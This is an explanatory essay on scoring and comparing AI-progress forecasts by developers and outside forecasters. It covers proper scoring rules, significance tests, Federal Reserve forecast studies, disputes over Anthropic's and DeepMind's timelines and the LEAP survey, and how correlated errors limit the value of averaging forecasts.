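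Still, the exercise turned a disagreement about the middle of the century into one that people could check within a few years. XPT teams had argued that training costs were stuck at around $10 million and that technology companies were cutting back. On the superforecasters' fastest path, the largest run in 2025 would have cost about $39 million, while Epoch AI's range implied $108–220 million. Training Grok 4 that year took about 5 × 10^26 operations. On H100s rented at $1.30 to $1.60 an hour and running at 40% of peak speed, that would have cost roughly $230–280 million in 8-bit arithmetic or $460–560 million in 16-bit. Even the lowest of these estimates for Grok 4 is slightly above Epoch AI's range and about six times the superforecasters' figure.

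*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* made a similar comparison with an older model by Ajeya Cotra, which moved the model's median date from 2050 to about 2090. Growth in spending was again one of the two main causes, along with how quickly computing gets cheaper.

But the inputs explain only part of the disagreement. With the superforecasters' inputs, the Direct Approach gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, down from 76% with Epoch AI's. Asked directly, the superforecasters said 3.75%. So the inputs account for about 23 points of a 72-point gap. Some of the rest is definition, since the survey defined transformative AI by economic growth, and the same people gave 13% to AGI by 2070. Most of it is probably that the superforecasters didn't accept the model. Better data on spending would not have changed their minds about whether enough compute produces transformative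 AI. (Epoch AI's staff didn't treat the defaults as their own overall view either.)

When neither side has a model, they can look for intermediate predictions instead. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put it at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. Together they searched for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs the most.

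Before a test is run, it helps to ask both forecasters how each possible result would change their forecasts. Suppose an insider sees a 50% chance that AI research will be automated by 2030, and would move to 70% if models pass a certain test in 2027 and to 30% if they fail. An outsider sees a 10% chance and would stay there either way. The result would change only the insider's forecast, so the outsider should be asked what evidence would change theirs.

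### Scoring forecasts after the outcome

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Here is an example with two invented forecasters and five questions.

| Outcome | Insider | Outsider | Insider's score | Outsider's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.16 | −0.15 |
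| 1 | 70% | 50% | 0.09 | 0.25 | −0.16 |
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 0.36 | 0.04 | +0.32 |
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 0.04 | 0.25 | −0.21 |
| 0 | 30% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.01 | +0.08 |
| Average | | | 0.118 | 0.142 | −0.024 |

The insider did slightly better overall, despite doing worse on both events that didn't happen.

The Brier score is proper, like the rule LEAP uses to reward its panel, so it favours honest answers. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) explains that a prize for the winner destroys this property. To win, someone in second place near the end should exaggerate their probabilities and hope for luck. In his department's 2010 World Cup contest, MacKay was leading with a few matches to go, so he switched to more cautious probabilities to protect his lead. They turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers' odds, which his closest rival had been submitting throughout. Publicity can act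 as a prize too, so both forecasters should submit all their answers in advance.

MacKay also warns that there's no fair way to compare scores from different sets of questions. Where it rains on one day in ten, a forecaster who always says 10% gets an average score of 0.09. Where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always says 50% gets a worse score, 0.25, but is no less skilled. So an insider's score on their own company's product launches can't be compared fairly with an outsider's score on international benchmarks.

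For numerical ranges, one proper score is the interval score. For an 80% range it is

width of the range + 10 × distance by which the outcome falls outside it

and again lower is better. The 10 is 2 divided by the 20% chance that the forecaster left for outcomes outside the range, so a 90% range has a multiplier of 20.

Suppose the insider predicts a benchmark score of 60 to 80 and the outsider predicts 45 to 85. If the result is 78, the insider scores 20 and the outsider 40. If the result is 84, the insider has missed by 4 points and scores 20 + 10 × 4 = 60, while the outsider still scores 40. The insider does better if the result falls within the narrower range or less than 2 points outside it. For quantities that grow by doubling, such as time horizons, it's better to score the logarithm, because otherwise a few large numbers dominate the average.

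### Testing whether the difference is luck

The insider's lead of 0.024 in the table could easily be luck. The usual test comes from Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*. It takes the differences in the last column and computes

DM = d̄ ÷ (s ÷ √T)

where d̄ is the average difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences and T is the number of questions. If the two forecasters are equally accurate and there are many questions, DM falls between about −2 and 2 in 95% of cases. Here it is −0.27, or −0.24 with a standard small-sample correction that the software company Aptech gives in its documentation. Five questions say almost nothing about who is better.

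The test works with many kinds of score, including the interval score. It also allows the two forecasters' errors to be correlated, as they often are when both use the same evidence. When someone forecasts a year ahead every month, consecutive forecasts share eleven months of events, so one surprise can cause errors in many of them. The standard deviation in the formula must therefore account for the correlation between successive differences, which usually makes DM smaller.

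### Testing whether the second forecast adds anything

A less accurate forecast can still be useful, if it contains something that the better one lacks. To test this, statisticians fit the regression

outcome = a + b × inside forecast + c × outside forecast + error

to a long series of past forecasts. If c is near zero, the outside forecast adds no predictive value once the inside one is known, and the inside forecast encompasses it. If b is also near 1 and a near zero, the best prediction is simply the inside forecast. If both b and c are clearly positive, a mixture beats either forecast alone.

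An estimate of c near zero is informative only if it is precise. With few observations, or two forecasts that nearly always agree, the regression can't reliably separate their contributions.

A simpler version requires b and c to add up to 1. It asks how much of the gap between the forecasts shows up in the outsider's error:

outcome − outside forecast = a + β × (inside forecast − outside forecast) + error

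Rearranging shows that b = β and c = 1 − β. With a set to zero, the five invented questions give β = 0.64, so c = 0.36. But the standard error is 0.57, so the data are compatible with giving either forecaster zero weight.

### The Federal Reserve's forecasts

Economists have had far more data. Staff at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, forecast inflation and output before each meeting on interest rates, and the bank keeps these forecasts secret for five years. Romer and Romer (2000), in *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, asked whether the staff forecasts contained information that commercial forecasters lacked.

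Their earlier working paper, *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (1996), used Federal Reserve forecasts from 1965 to 1991 and forecasts from three commercial sources: the forecasting firm DRI and two surveys that each take the median of many forecasters. It estimated the simpler regression, with the Federal Reserve as the insider. Beyond the current quarter, β for inflation was typically between 1 and 1.5. So when the forecasts differed, inflation on average differed from the commercial forecast by at least the whole gap, and someone who had both could have ignored the commercial one.

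The result held up under several checks. β stayed around 1 even without the early 1980s, when the Federal Reserve correctly predicted the sharp fall in inflation. It also stayed there when Romer and Romer used the Federal Reserve's forecast from the previous month, which gave the bank older information than the commercial forecasters had. Results for output varied more, and some coefficients were well below 1, so the commercial forecasts of output sometimes deserved weight.

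The Romers doubted that early access to data explained the Federal Reserve's better forecasts, since the bank sees most statistics only a few days before the public. They also doubted that inside knowledge of interest-rate plans was the reason, because interest rates take at least three or four quarters to have much effect and the bank's forecasts were already better one or two quarters ahead. They credited the bank's large staff, who they thought were better at interpreting public information.

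Later data cast doubt on that explanation. D'Agostino and Whelan (2007), in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, ran the full regression on two periods, using the median of a survey of professional forecasters as the outside forecast. These are their results for inflation.

| Period and horizon | b (Federal Reserve) | c (commercial) | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
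| 1974–1991, current quarter | 0.63 | 0.38 | 82% |
| 1974–1991, a year ahead | 1.57 | −0.53 | 65% |
| 1992–2001, current quarter | 0.71 | 0.20 | 54% |
| 1992–2001, a year ahead | 0.28 | 0.34 | 10% |

The Federal Reserve kept its advantage for forecasts of the current quarter but lost it for forecasts a year ahead, where neither coefficient in the later period differs significantly from zero. The commercial forecasts still weren't good, with squared errors 18% larger than those of a rule that inflation would match its average over the previous four quarters. Inflation had become steadier, which left less variation to predict. The Federal Reserve's forecasts of output a year ahead were significantly worse than those from a rule that assumed average growth.

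D'Agostino and Whelan suggest that insiders knew how much inflation the bank would tolerate, and that this advantage shrank after 1994, when the bank began announcing its decisions and explaining its views. A large staff, by contrast, should have helped in both periods. An AI developer's advantage could also shrink if it published more of its internal results. An estimate of c from one period might then be misleading in the next.

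The estimate of −0.53 was statistically significant, so the commercial forecast did contain information, although a user should have moved away from it rather than towards it. This can happen when outsiders react too slowly to something insiders have already seen. A c that isn't positive therefore doesn't prove that the outside forecast is worthless.

### Why AI forecasts rarely allow these tests

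Small samples make it hard to compare forecasters. D'Agostino and Whelan had 69 quarters in their first period but only 40 in their second, too few to estimate the coefficients precisely for forecasts a year ahead. The XPT had only 38 resolved questions after three years, and few of those were about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the accuracy of its best and worst groups of participants differed by just 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030.

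It takes many questions to separate skill from luck. MacKay calculates that if two forecasters are typically 10 percentage points apart on 100 questions, their average Brier scores have to differ by more than 0.02 to rule out luck with reasonable confidence. This threshold shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so it is about 0.045 for 20 questions and 0.063 for 10. Yet someone who knew the true probabilities would beat someone who was always 10 points off by only 0.01 on average, a difference that would take about 400 questions to detect.

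Simulations give similar results. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) found that in a simulated tournament of 100 questions, a forecaster with a typical error of 10 points beat one with an error of 15 points only about three-quarters of the time. With 20 questions, the better forecaster would win a little over 60% of the time. The best forecaster is less likely to win a large tournament. With 300 contestants, some of them nearly perfect, the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, because many slightly worse forecasters each had a chance to get lucky. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) estimated that the winner of a contest on that tournament's 64 matches would have needed about 576 matches to have a 95% chance of winning, even if her probabilities were exactly right.

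These calculations treat outcomes as independent, but many AI outcomes depend on the same overall pace of progress. If the score differences on twenty questions have an average correlation of 0.3, the twenty questions provide only about as much evidence as 20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 3 independent questions.

Benchmarks also change between the forecast and the outcome. When METR expanded its task set, for example, its time-horizon estimates changed enough to turn a correct forecast into a wrong one. Whoever writes the forecasting question therefore has to specify which version of the benchmark counts and how the question will be resolved if the benchmark's makers replace that version.

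A developer's failure to state a probability may not prevent a fair comparison on a single question. Greenblatt gave a 6% chance to Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027. If it doesn't arrive by then, Greenblatt's Brier score is 0.004 (lower is better), while Anthropic's is 0.25 if "expect" meant 50% and 0.49 if it meant 70%. If it does arrive, Greenblatt's score is 0.88 and Anthropic's is 0.25 or 0.09. Any reading of "expect" above 6% gives the same winner in each case. Over many questions, however, the size of each win matters, and a critic could change the overall result by choosing how to read the developer's words.

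### What ten or twenty questions can show

Ten or twenty questions can reveal a large bias, but they are too few to rank two good forecasters. A forecaster with no bias would guess too low on nine or more of ten independent questions only about 1% of the time. Overconfidence shows up almost as quickly, since four or fewer of ten well-calibrated 80% ranges would contain the outcome less than 1% of the time. Both checks work best when the outcomes have different causes. Ten benchmarks that all depend on one new model are closer to a single question, so it would be better to include some questions about power supply, prices or customers' use of AI.

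When a comparison has only a few questions, numerical questions are usually better than yes-or-no ones. The answer to "Will the time horizon exceed 24 hours?" is the same whether the horizon turns out to be 25 hours or 250, while asking for a range shows how far off each forecaster was and in which direction.

Scoring a simple rule, such as a continued trend, on the same questions also helps. Two forecasters who both saw a trend line or a market price may do equally well because neither added anything to it. *The copier line* distinguishes whether an AI forecasting system matches superforecasters from whether either matches the market price that both were shown.

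A comparison based on a short list of questions is best repeated with new ones. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes four quarterly contests between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best forecasting bots, with the same method and new questions each quarter. The professionals led by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, then by 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0. The second lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.079), so that contest alone would have left open which team was better, but the professionals led in all four.

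## Where have developers and outside forecasters published different answers?

Developers and outsiders have seldom answered the same set of questions. More often, a developer makes a statement, an outsider turns it into a testable claim, and readers have to work out how much the two really disagree. Four disagreements from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to trace to differences in definitions, evidence, reasoning or incentives.

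### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

Anthropic worded its forecast more strongly in some places than in others. It wrote "we expect" in a blog post about its March 2025 recommendations to the White House, but the Amodei essay cited in that post said powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. The recommendations themselves said that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", as Redwood Research points out. But they also said it "will be built during this Administration", which Greenblatt reads as perhaps an 80% chance by January 2029.

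Amodei describes a system with a Nobel Prize winner's intellect that can also do anything a person can do through a computer, work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Greenblatt reduced this to his three tests for July 2027: automating AI research, remote scientific work and remote white-collar jobs. The AI doesn't have to do all those jobs at once, because there may not be enough chips. The forecast clearly fails if AI obviously can't do any of the three.

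Greenblatt wanted to learn sooner who was right. Anthropic had published no forecasts for early 2026 apart from Amodei's about code, so he wrote a timeline on its behalf. He started from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which systems about as capable as powerful AI arrive in September 2027. He judged that by October 2025, AI had only reached the scenario's level for June 2025. Reaching powerful AI by March 2027 would require 27 months of the scenario's progress in 17 months, so he shortened every step to about 60% of its original length.

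| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3x | 1.5-hour engineering tasks, half the time |
| March 2026 | 1.8x | a day's work, more often than not |
| June 2026 | almost 3x | two weeks' work, more often than not |
| September 2026 | about 5x | many months' work, more often than not |
| December 2026 | – | all research engineering |
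| February 2027 | – | all AI research |
| March 2027 | – | everything in the description of powerful AI |

Greenblatt thought December 2026 would look roughly like the March row. He expected METR's time horizons, growing at their usual rate, to reach 16 hours at 50% success by then. He halved this to one working day for engineering work inside an AI company, which he expected to be harder for AI than METR's tasks. Cotra, who writes Planned Obsolescence, extended the same trend in January 2026 and got a similar time horizon of a little under 20 hours.

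He considered several reasons why progress might be faster than the trend. AI could speed up its own development, but he estimated that making engineers 10 times as fast might make overall progress only about 70% faster. A breakthrough could break the trend, but breakthroughs that large seemed to come about once a decade. He had most sympathy for the objection that AI had gone from barely doing software engineering on its own to doing it decently in eighteen months, and that every specific benchmark looked likely to be saturated within a year or two. But he thought that even if AI took over all engineering by the end of 2026, powerful AI would probably not arrive by early 2027, because the remaining step might take one to four years.

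Progress in 2026 was faster than Greenblatt's trend. By July the best models had passed the trend's 3-hour mark at 80% success and reached its 16-hour mark at 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes new results that METR published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. METR had added longer tasks, so these results don't measure quite the same quantity Greenblatt forecast. Revenue also grew faster than he forecast. He expected AI companies to earn about $100 billion a year by May 2027, and Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached that rate by July 2026.

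But progress fell much further short of the timeline. Half of a 40-hour week is 20 hours, or two and a half days of engineering inside a company, while the timeline called for two weeks by June and many months by September. Even half may be too generous, since Naam found that benchmark-based horizons greatly overstate the length of tasks AI can complete in OpenAI's real work. AI also has not taken over research engineering, as the timeline requires for December. According to a critic's list in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks.

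Amodei's forecast hasn't failed yet. AI already meets part of his description, which mentions proving unsolved theorems. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. AI is further behind on office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard for an employee.

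The result may therefore depend on AI research. The AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, and if it arrived by June of that year, Anthropic's forecast wouldn't clearly fail. Greenblatt said in advance that if progress kept up with the timeline until June 2026, he would raise his probability from 6% to only about 15%. Progress didn't keep up. Given METR's later findings on acceleration, the probability looks higher than 6% but still lower than 50%.

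Wording could account for more than half of the original gap. The two sides were 44 points apart if Anthropic meant 50%, but 19 points apart if it meant 25%, which Greenblatt thought "could" might imply. Private evidence probably mattered less, because the acceleration that METR measured began around October 2025, seven months after Anthropic made its forecast. Most of the rest came from different reasoning, since Anthropic apparently expected AI to speed up AI research soon and Greenblatt expected that only from much better models. The blog post may have used stronger words than the submission because a near date makes policy recommendations sound urgent, or because of careless editing.

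### A fourfold gain in productivity

A dispute about Claude Mythos Preview also concerned how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's staff estimated their productivity gain at about fourfold. But experiments also need compute, so the company estimated that doubling the pace of progress would require a gain of about 40-fold.

Greenblatt objected to both numbers in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. "Fourfold" could mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as having everybody think, type and hold meetings four times as fast. It could mean that AI helps as much as quadrupling the staff, which is a much smaller benefit. Or it could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, although people might not have done some of that work without it.

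In the first sense, Greenblatt put the gain at about 1.55x, with low confidence. He thought well-informed Anthropic employees would say something closer to 1.5x than 4x. If he came to believe the gain was 4x, his median date for an Automated Coder would move from four years away to 1.3 years away.

He also doubted the 40-fold figure. His own conversion is

research progress = L^0.55 × C^0.45

overall progress = ⅔ × research progress + ⅓

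where L is how many times faster people work and C is how many times more compute they have for experiments. The final ⅓ is progress from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. The crux is the exponent on L, which is high if research depends mostly on people and low if it depends mostly on compute. Greenblatt considers values of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too. Put into the same formula, Anthropic's 40-fold figure corresponds to an exponent of about 0.25.

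| Exponent on L | Overall progress if L = 4 | L needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (Anthropic's figure) | 1.27x | 40x |
| 0.30 | 1.34x | 21x |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt's best guess) | 1.76x | 5.3x |
| 0.70 | 2.09x | 3.7x |

The two disagreements nearly cancel out, so comparing only the overall results would hide them. Anthropic's 4x figure and low exponent imply that overall progress is 1.27 times as fast, while Greenblatt's 1.55x figure and higher exponent imply 1.18 times.

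Both results now look too low. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before and, in Mowshowitz's summary, attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If AI caused between half and all of the extra speed, Greenblatt's formula implies that people were working 2.6 to 4.7 times as fast. With an exponent of 0.25, they would have been working about 8 to 30 times as fast. That is hard to believe, even if later models helped more, because staff had reported a fourfold gain in March. This check is rough, because METR's interval was wide and its period began before Mythos Preview. But it suggests that Greenblatt was closer on the conversion and that by the autumn the gain was well above his 1.55x.

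Anthropic has since said that the poll covered only projects people would have worked on anyway, which excluded some of the low-value work that worried Greenblatt. This answers part of the objection but doesn't explain the 40-fold figure.

Greenblatt also criticised Anthropic's argument that any acceleration up to Mythos Preview came from earlier models and so was little evidence about the new one. He thought this was backward, because if weaker models had sped up research, a stronger one should speed it up more. His reasoning seems right, at least for forecasting the next model.

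The gap between 4x and 1.55x arose largely because "productivity" was undefined, and the gap between 40x and 5.3x came largely from different models of research. Anthropic also had evidence that Greenblatt lacked, since it hadn't released Mythos Preview to the public. It had an incentive to report a large productivity gain, which advertises its product, and a small effect on overall progress, which keeps it below its own threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress. Nothing shows that either incentive changed a number, but they would favour the combination that Anthropic published.

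### Dates for artificial general intelligence

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was two to three years away. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) converts this to 2028 or 2029. In November his co-founder Shane Legg gave "Minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). LEAP's panel had given much later dates in its eighth survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May and published in June. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

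Even those dates overstate the panel's confidence, because they are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Given that condition, the median expert put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, reaching 50% only around 2057. These figures are approximate, since the medians may come from different people. Legg gave a 65% chance of reaching his AGI milestone before 2028, while the typical expert gave a 20% chance of reaching a differently defined AGI by 2039.

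LEAP's milestone requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. A single occupation in which the system falls short could therefore delay the milestone for years. More than half of the panel must also agree that such a system exists.

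Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* describes his proposal to train a system on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity. That demands more originality than most jobs do, but an expensive prototype could pass. The name "Minimal AGI" suggests a lower standard than either.

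Developers don't agree with each other on what AGI means either. *GPT-6 Astra è davvero AGI o non siamo ancora capaci di misurarla?* (Ballerano, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman thought people could already call GPT-6 Astra AGI in September, though he described the concept as grey and even "spiritual". OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI more precisely, as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Even the Forecasting Research Institute describes its milestone in two ways. A footnote to its summary refers to beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile but doesn't require every occupation.

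Newer evidence explains little of the gap. In May, when the panel was answering, Hassabis suggested that AGI might arrive around 2030 or sooner, which was already about 20 years before the panel's median. His date has moved by only a year or two since.

The panel has also revised its forecasts more slowly. Among experts who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average expected impact of AI by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale. Hassabis's forecast, by comparison, was five to ten years in December 2025 and two to three years in October 2026, though The Free Press Journal notes that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures.

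Incentives may explain some of the difference, since Hassabis acknowledged that he used some urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. But he was explaining his tone and didn't say he had changed a forecast date. Differing definitions probably matter more, but finding out how much more would require asking Hassabis, Legg and the panel about the same milestone.

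In August, Anthropic asked its staff and the US public identical questions. AI was expected to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 by 91% of staff and 39% of the public, a gap that different wording can't explain. NDTV reports that the public share rose to 44% in a repeat survey of 7,613 adults in September. That rise is too large to be sampling error.

TecnoAndroid reports that Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while US workers expected 28%. The figure was 33% among Americans in computing, engineering and science, and 40% among regular AI users in those fields. Matching people by occupation and AI use therefore closes only 12 of the 47 points. The other 35 could reflect private evidence, company culture or incentives. They could also arise because AI is better at the jobs people do at Anthropic, since each person answered about their own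 job. Sacher and colleagues also found that 59% of staff said AI cut the time for suitable tasks to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work.

The survey also shows that staff were less bullish than the company's official forecast. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查：大多数员工相信到 2030 年 AI 能完成至少八成工作* (2026), the median employee expected that AI could do 95% of the work of developing a new model by the end of 2030. An employee who expected AI to run all AI research by early 2027 would presumably have said 100%. This fits Greenblatt's remark that he knew of nobody at Anthropic except Amodei and Clark who expected this so early.

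The public also expected a large change, which is easy to miss when comparing their answers only with those of staff. Their answers implied economic growth of 5.4% in 2030, compared with 17.1% for staff and actual growth of 2.2% in 2025.

### LEAP's 23%

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced LEAP's first results in *Introducing LEAP*, which contrasted the forecasts of LEAP's experts with those of AI company leaders. Amodei had said that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything. Elon Musk had said it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human by the end of 2025. The average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any software engineer and develops cancer cures on its own.

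But the survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose each as the best match at the end of 2030. The answers are predicted shares of votes, not probabilities, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean a 55% chance of victory. Yarrow Bouchard, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem, and titotal analysed it in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

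Here is a version of titotal's example. An expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, the expert thinks 90% of the panel will vote "rapid", and if it doesn't, 20% will do so anyway. The expected share of votes is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

LEAP scored this question by squared error, so an expert who gives the less likely case a 23% chance does best by reporting that average, 36%. Under absolute error, the same expert would do best by answering 20%, the share in the likelier case.

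Working backwards under the same assumptions about voting, an expert who answers 23% thinks rapid progress has only a 4% chance. If the expert instead expects 70% of the panel to vote "rapid" when it happens and 5% when it doesn't, the same answer implies a 28% chance. The contrast with company leaders could therefore be larger or smaller than the institute reported. Some people also surely answered the simpler question, though nobody can now tell how many. One superforecaster, David Mathers, said that he had, and the institute had mixed up the questions in its own report.

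The institute corrected both the report and the announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. It also accepted Bouchard's earlier point that the scenario only had to be the best match of the three.

The institute defended the question itself because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote gives forecasters something to be scored on. Ezra Karger of the institute added that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's main findings, so the error had little effect on them. titotal agreed that the error didn't invalidate the rest of the report, but suggested asking for the probability directly and adding a question about the vote for scoring. This seems clearly better, since it would take the panel only a little more time.

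Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. Even the slow scenario included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, while Metaculus users didn't expect a reliable household robot until 2032. Anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described had to choose "slow" as the nearest option. Starting the scale so high may also have made faster progress seem more normal, though the survey can't show whether it did.

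Wording and reporting errors affect how large the gap in expectations about rapid progress appears but not its direction, because answers to other questions in the same surveys also differed from developers' forecasts in that direction. For example, the median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, while Amodei had warned that unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years.

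One of the clearer questions was settled in November 2026, when AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open problems in mathematics. The median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of them by 2040, which amounts to about 8% by November 2026 if the chance was the same every year. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027, and reports that AI seems to have solved another of the problems in September. Over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for a similar milestone.

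The leaders' broader claims have been less accurate. Musk's date was too early, since almost a year after it passed, none of the six models that Hong tested met the standard for an employee. The deadline for Amodei's claim is the end of 2027.

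## How much does a second forecast add when forecasters share data?

Disagreements like these at least show that neither side simply copied the other. When an outside forecast agrees with a developer's, it's harder to know how much the outside one adds. That depends mostly on error correlation, the tendency of both forecasts to be too high or too low together.

### The effective number of forecasts

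Suppose we average the forecasts of n forecasters who predict the same quantity. None of them leans high or low on average, and each one's errors have the same standard deviation, σ. The errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of r.

1. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ², counting each pair twice.
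2. Averaging divides the sum by n and so divides its variance by n². The average's error therefore has a variance of σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] ÷ n.
3. If the errors were independent, the average of m forecasts would have an error variance of σ² ÷ m.

The two averages are equally accurate when

m = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

This m is the effective number of forecasts. The result comes from Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). If r is positive, m never exceeds 1/r, however many forecasters join. Clemen and Winkler call such limits "remarkably low".

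| Error correlation | Two forecasts are worth | Ten forecasts are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Forecasters' errors are often highly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three AI models that made forecasts, so by this formula the three are worth about 1.2 independent ones, though the paper's own figure is 1.3. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) cites a review in which combining two older statistical methods reduced errors by an average of 6.6%. Combining two equally accurate, independent forecasts should have reduced them by 29%. Under the formula, a 6.6% reduction corresponds to a correlation of about 0.74.

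The formula also assumes that the forecasters share no bias. If they all forecast 5 points too low on average, the average of their forecasts has the same bias, and adding more such forecasters doesn't reduce it.

### Ten forecasters and one shared signal

Sharing data can cause a high correlation even when everyone uses the data sensibly. For example, ten people might forecast a benchmark score. They all know a public trend line, which points to 60, and each has some private evidence, such as their own tests of recent models. The trend line and each person's private evidence all have a typical error of 4 points, and these errors are independent. Working alone, each forecaster does best by weighting the trend line and their private evidence equally.

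Every forecast's error is then half the trend line's error plus half the forecaster's private error. Each half is typically 2 points, so a forecast's typical error is √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 points. Half of the error variance is common to all ten forecasts, so r = 0.5, and they are worth 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones. Their average has a typical error of 2.1 points. Averaging a million forecasts would only reduce this to 2.0, because averaging removes the private errors but not the trend line's.

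The group has much better information than this. It has eleven equally good signals, the trend line and ten pieces of private evidence, so the best estimate gives each of them one eleventh of the weight and has a typical error of only 1.2 points. Nobody made a mistake, but the plain average counts the trend line ten times, so it gives the trend line one half of the weight and each piece of private evidence one twentieth.

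Worse individual forecasts can make a better average. If all ten people ignored the trend line and reported only their private evidence, each person's typical error would rise from 2.8 points to 4, but the typical error of their average would fall from 2.1 to 1.3. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* found the same pattern on Estimize, a website where people forecast company earnings. Users who viewed more public information first made more accurate forecasts but gave too little weight to their private information, which made the site's consensus less accurate. Experiments that hid information from randomly chosen users confirmed this, and Estimize then switched to a "blind" platform.

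This also means the most useful extra forecaster may not be the most accurate one. Adding an eleventh person like the other ten would reduce the average's typical error from 2.10 points to 2.09. Adding a much less accurate person, with a typical error of 4 points but entirely separate evidence, would reduce it to about 1.9 if that person's forecast had a weight of 22%.

### Correcting for shared information

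Suppose the ten forecasts average 63. The trend line points to 60, so the private evidence must average 66. The best estimate is then

(60 + 10 × 66) ÷ 11 = 65.5

When forecasters share evidence and then each adjust for what they know privately, the average of their forecasts adjusts too little. The best combined forecast is therefore further from the trend line than the average is.

Kim, Lim and Shaw (2001) showed mathematically in *The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast as a Summary Forecast* that this happens when stock analysts forecast company earnings. Their remedy is to take the latest average and add a positive multiple of its most recent change. In the example, all ten people would have forecast 60 before they got their private evidence. The average then rose by 3 points to 63, and adding nine elevenths of that rise gives 65.5 again. The right multiple would be smaller if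 some of the rise came from news that everyone saw, since such news already has plenty of weight in the average.

*Consensus Forecasts and Inefficient Information Aggregation* (Crowe, 2010) tested the idea on forecasts of economic growth in many countries. The average forecasts gave too much weight to old public information, and a simple adjustment reduced their errors by 5%. As the example would suggest, the individual forecasters weren't irrational. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern in other economic forecasts, where averages reacted too little to news.

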